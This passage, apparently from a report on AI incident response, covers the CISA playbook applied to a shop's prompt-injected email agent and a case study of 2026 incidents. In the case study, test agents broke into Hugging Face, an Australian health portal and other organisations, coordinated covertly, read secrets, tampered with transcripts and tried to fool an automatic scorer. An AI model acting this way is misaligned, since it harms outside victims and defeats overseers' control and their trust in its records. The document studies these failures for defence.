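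The playbook came out of two exercises in 2024 in which companies and officials talked through an invented attack. The first was held in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA says Amazon Web Services, IBM, Palantir and Cisco also took part. The AI company Scale AI hosted the second, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists what the agency wanted to learn, including how companies respond to an attack with several stages and what information they could share. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so the playbook has had more testing than most guidance on AI incidents, though discussing an invented attack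 is much easier than reporting a real one over lawyers' objections.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with private companies and other governments. Its partners can email a report or use CISA's encrypted web form, and companies outside the partnership can write to the JCDC too. The playbook's checklist has nine headings. For the attack on the email agent, the shop could fill them in like this:

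| Heading | What the shop could send |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed attack on an email agent, which the shop discovered itself |
| First detection | Unusual refund totals at 09:00, with the attacker's email addresses |
| System and network vulnerabilities | A connector that could open any customer's record |
| Affected AI systems | The model's name and version, the connector and the agent's permissions |
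| Victims | 670 customers, with their names left out |
| Wider effects | $2,650 lost, and possibly other shops that use the same connector |
| Mitigations | Permissions narrowed, planted note removed |
| Attacker | Unknown, but the refunds went to one account |
| Technical data | The hostile email, the planted note and the agent's replies |

The checklist suits AI better than the state forms do, because it covers the adversarial prompt, the model's response and the outside systems the model could reach. But much of it, such as the questions about changed file extensions and odd entries in the Windows registry, comes from ordinary malware investigations. Like CVE records, it has no place to record how often the attack works.

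CISA then sorts the report, checks it, combines it with what it already knows and removes identifying details. It may warn other victims, share ways to detect the attack or act against the attacker's servers. The sender can limit who sees the report with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colour labels run from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The labels are a convention among security teams and have no legal force of their own.

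CISA excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment from the playbook and refers them to each organisation's own procedures. California's reporting duty mostly covers deaths, injuries and very large losses. An incident can fall under both, such as a cyberattack that injures somebody, and reporting it to CISA doesn't replace reporting it to the state.

CISA's director at the time, Jen Easterly, promised in the agency's press release that "this playbook will be regularly updated." There was no sign of a second edition by December 2026, and CISA seems not to have published how many reports it has received under the playbook or what came of them. The JCDC appears to still exist, but CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and it is unclear how many people still work on AI reports. A report is still worth sending if it takes the shop an hour, but the shop shouldn't count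 on an answer.

### Sharing among developers, and a centre for everyone else

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and new capabilities that could endanger the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

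A jailbreak is a good candidate for this kind of exchange. If one wording works on several companies' models, the first to notice it can warn the others before anyone publishes it. The exchanges are confidential, though, so outsiders can't check whether members share their embarrassing failures or only the harmless ones. The agreement also doesn't cover nonmembers, including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and millions of businesses like the shop.

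Banks, hospitals and retailers use a broader model, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Members report what they have seen, and analysts remove the names, look for patterns and warn the other members. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI threats across critical infrastructure. It is unclear how far the department has got. The plan also asked for CISA's general incident-response playbooks to cover AI, which would supply some of the technical advice that the collaboration playbook omits.

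An AI-ISAC could have helped on the Saturday of the attack if the attacker had also targeted forty other shops with the same connector. The wording of the emails would be the least useful thing to share, since the attacker can change it in seconds. The account that received the refunds is harder to replace, and every shop could block payments to it. If the other shops also learned the method, an email that makes the agent save a note and obey it two days later, they would know to check their agents' notes.

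However, AI may not need its own centre. The shop's agent is an AI system, but the shop could report to the existing retailers' ISAC. A separate centre would bring together people who understand models, while the existing centres have members who trust each other and know what refund fraud looks like. Gekker and colleagues recommend trusted systems for sharing incident reports and security lessons across AI developers, industry and government, and either kind of centre could provide them. A common report format is probably needed first. Any of these centres could use it, and a new centre without one would have to start by deciding what information to ask for.

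### Why companies keep quiet

A company that shares details of an incident gives other people information they could use against it. The main US protection against this is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The agency CISA relies on this law for the protections in its playbook.

| Fear | Protection | What remains exposed |
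|---|---|---|
| Customers will use the report in a lawsuit | Immunity for sharing in the way the law specifies, with no loss of legal privilege | The company can still be sued over the leak itself |
| A regulator will use it to impose a fine | American authorities may not use shared indicators for regulatory enforcement | Irish and other foreign authorities are not bound by the law |
| Competitors that exchange information will break antitrust law | An exemption for exchanging threat indicators and defences | Agreements on prices, customers or release dates |
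| The incident will become news | Exemption from public-records requests, removal of names, colour labels | An unusual incident can identify the company even without its name |

How the law treats shared information depends on whether it counts as a threat indicator. The hostile email probably does, because it shows how to exploit a weakness in a computer system. The customers' names don't, and the law requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat before they share. It is doubtful that a jailbreak that produces a recipe for poison counts, because nobody has broken into anything. If one developer tells another that its unreleased model has become unexpectedly good at biology, that is even less likely to count, and it is quite close to the kind of commercial information that antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to discuss. This may be an obstacle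 for the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers dangerous capabilities as well as attacks.

The 2015 law that provides this protection expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only for a limited time. A company's lawyer should check that the law is in force on the day the company shares anything. The lawyer should also check that the chosen channel qualifies, because immunity for reports to the government depends on using the process that the Department of Homeland Security set up.

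No legal protection can fully remove the fear of bad publicity, because one careless recipient can forward a confidential report to a journalist. The shop can reduce the risk by sharing only what other shops need, which is the refund account and the method of attack. It can share both without revealing that its payment system checked for unusual totals only every three hours.

Even with perfect protection, the shop would gain almost nothing by reporting, because it has already had its incident and the warning helps only others. An ISAC can change this by sending warnings only to members who contribute. That would give the shop a reason to spend an hour on the checklist, but shops that don't contribute would still be exposed to the same email.

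## How the AI incidents of 2026 were handled

Within hours of the attack, the head of the shop had to decide whom to tell. In three real incidents in 2026, the same decision took days or months. In each, an AI developer's agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests without being told to. OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal in June and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, in July. Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests that went back to April.

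The table compares the two OpenAI incidents. The figures in brackets count the days since the break-in began.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in begins | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim notices | Probably 13 July (2) | Not before OpenAI wrote to it |
| OpenAI learns of it | 20 July (9) | 11 August (54) |
| Containment | Hugging Face by 16 July (5), OpenAI from 19 July (8) | Unclear |
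| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9) | 10 September (84) |
| Authorities hear | Police or similar, by 16 July (5) | Australian Signals Directorate, 15 September (89) |
| Public hears | 16 July from Hugging Face (5), 21 July from OpenAI (10) | 24 September (98) |
| Detailed report | 26 August (46) | Government investigation opened in September |

### Two alerts before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. They ran their own code in 41 parts of the system that processes Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined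 the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes several earlier chances to stop such behaviour:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
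- On 5 July, a second alert followed the crash of an internal software store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials.
- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed. Six minutes after midnight (UTC) that night, agents were on the internet again.

The monitoring therefore worked two weeks before the attack, and the mistake on 27 June was to let the test continue. That mistake is understandable because the agents were taking a hacking test, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working.

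Information was also poorly shared. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that its significance was not apparent to the leaders of incident response in early July. They apparently treated the crash as a vulnerability in one piece of software, fixed it and restarted the tests. The verdict in the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) seems right.

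Both alerts came at a weekend, as did most of the attack and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. That may be a coincidence, but Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The third alert concerned OpenAI's own research systems and came on Sunday 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

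By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning.

OpenAI has since decided that its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, these limits would have required a pause by 13:03, and OpenAI says the secrets were stolen at 14:43. The new rule would probably have prevented the theft, provided that staff had a quick way to stop the tests. In August, OpenAI was still building a quick way to do this across the company.

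The rule would have helped less on 27 June, because the responders already knew the alert was real but thought it was harmless. In such cases, responders need a list of behaviours that require a stop even when nobody can see any damage. OpenAI said in August that it was developing such triggers, covering attempts to cross security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

OpenAI also says its new monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the old monitoring had given 14 days' warning.

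By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the attack was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version. A playbook's instructions for switching off a model don't help with a copy that is missing from the company's list.

### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it or which model the attacker had used. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

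The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company again so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

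The first public statement from OpenAI (2026), on 21 July, gives the company slightly too much credit by saying that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity of 19 July, but connected it to Hugging Face only by comparing its findings with the victim's.

Neither company knew that the other was involved, so neither could have looked up the right person to call. An earlier exchange of technical details might have helped. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the server's name, but if it had recognised the name by 16 July, one question to OpenAI could have settled the matter four days sooner.

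Hugging Face's response looks good by comparison. It detected the break-in after about two days and published a notice about three days later. The effect of its containment is less clear. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, so part of the attack may have ended without Hugging Face's intervention.

### The evidence that survived

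According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs the agents had left on an outside computer. It turned to AI models to read the logs quickly, but the commercial ones refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues met a similar obstacle at OpenAI, which had to give them a version of its model without the cyber filters. Both cases support the warning from Meghnagi and colleagues.

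OpenAI's records had several weaknesses:

- The copy of the message board that the outside investigators used dates from 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by the day before, so they could have changed it. The investigators think this unlikely but cannot rule it out.
- Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions.
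- More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted as experiments. All those the investigators found were small and obvious.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records, but they are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Keeping the logs on a separate machine where they cannot be changed, as Dehghantanha recommends, would have removed much of the doubt.

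### 98 days at the Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal denied it access to some of the information, and the agent got in anyway. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

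The slow handling of the break-in was worse than the damage. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 30 to tell Services Australia. The agency took five more days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity. The prime minister told the public nine days later, 98 days after the break-in.

Both OpenAI and the Australian government failed to detect the break-in for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it during a review of its agents' past behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The government had not noticed anything, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency needed to keep logs for at least 84 days to still have any from 18 June when OpenAI wrote, which is less than the 180 days that CERT-In asks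 for in India.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the next 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a false report wastes the victim's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional notice and corrected it later. In July it had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials. Those credentials might still have worked, while the visit to the portal was already weeks old. That difference explains why OpenAI was in less of a hurry, but hardly why it took a month.

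Halfway through that month, on 26 August, OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack and promised in it to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties. Services Australia waited another 15 days after that report.

OpenAI eventually gave notice by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report vulnerabilities, which Albanese called unacceptable. The mailbox is meant for security reports, but it suits a researcher who has found a flaw better than a company whose agent has already broken in. A phone call to the Signals Directorate would have saved five days. Services Australia is also partly to blame, because it needed a rule that any message admitting a break-in goes to the national cyber agency at once. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

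The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and whether anyone had broken the law. It also asked for the data to be moved from the portal, an old system, to a better-protected one. OpenAI said it was giving the organisations involved technical information for their investigations.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, so if the first breach happened that month, between 91 and 120 days passed before the public heard of it. Those dates alone don't show whether most of the delay came from slow detection or slow notification. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, so Anthropic may have searched for breaches because of that statement.

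The word "misconfigured" suggests that the failure came before any response could begin, since a response playbook starts when somebody notices a problem. An easier remedy here is to have a second person check, before each test starts, which outside systems the agent can reach. The check would have to include trying to connect, because a person who only reads the settings may repeat the first person's mistake.

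### Mostly the developers' own word

Three cases is a very small sample, two of them come from one company, and all involve large developers. None resembles the shop's case, in which an outsider hijacks an agent that a business runs for its customers. The Indian organisations whose systems AI agents entered are more like ordinary businesses than these developers are.

The sample also depends on which developers reviewed their agents' past activity, since a developer that never does so will have a shorter list of incidents even if its agents misbehave just as often. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by reviewing old activity, and the week before Australia's announcement it had revealed six other cases of misbehaviour by its agents, ITPro reports.

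OpenAI itself is the main source for the decisions that matter most here, such as the one on 27 June. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, but OpenAI's investigation process and its planned repairs were outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some choices in drafting and editing.

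The work of Wijk and colleagues still shows why outside evaluators are worth having. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both said that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that believed the first explanation might move the answers somewhere safer and leave the scorer unchanged.

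### What a playbook would have prevented

| Failure | Kind | Would a playbook have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | Authority to stop | Probably, if it listed secret messages between agents as a reason to stop |
| OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July, and agents were online again that night | Authority to restart | Possibly, if it required staff to attack the repaired system first |
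| Stopping the tests took five and a half hours on 19 July | Authority to stop | Probably, with a switch that works |
| Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for 54 days | Detection | No |
| OpenAI took 30 days to tell Services Australia, and then used a public mailbox | Knowing whom to call | Yes, with a deadline and a list of contacts |
| Services Australia took five days to tell the Signals Directorate | Knowing whom to call | Yes |
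| Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs | Evidence | Yes, by having another model ready |
| Agents could have altered OpenAI's records | Evidence | Only if OpenAI had built separate logs beforehand |
| Anthropic set up its tests wrongly | Prevention | No |

A playbook would not have removed the agents' reason to cheat either. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Taking out the impossible tasks might have done more to prevent the cheating than any response procedure.

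The answers marked "probably" also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If one in a thousand of 20,000 agents set off a harmless alert, a rule to stop the work at every alert would interrupt it 20 times, and staff would soon want to relax the rule. A rule that pauses only the agents involved would be easier to tolerate, but it would fail if responders could not tell which agents were in contact with each other.

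OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is now adding a procedure for misaligned agents to it. A fair test of the new version would be to send the 27 June alert, on a Saturday, to on-call staff who have never seen it, and time how long they take to stop the run.
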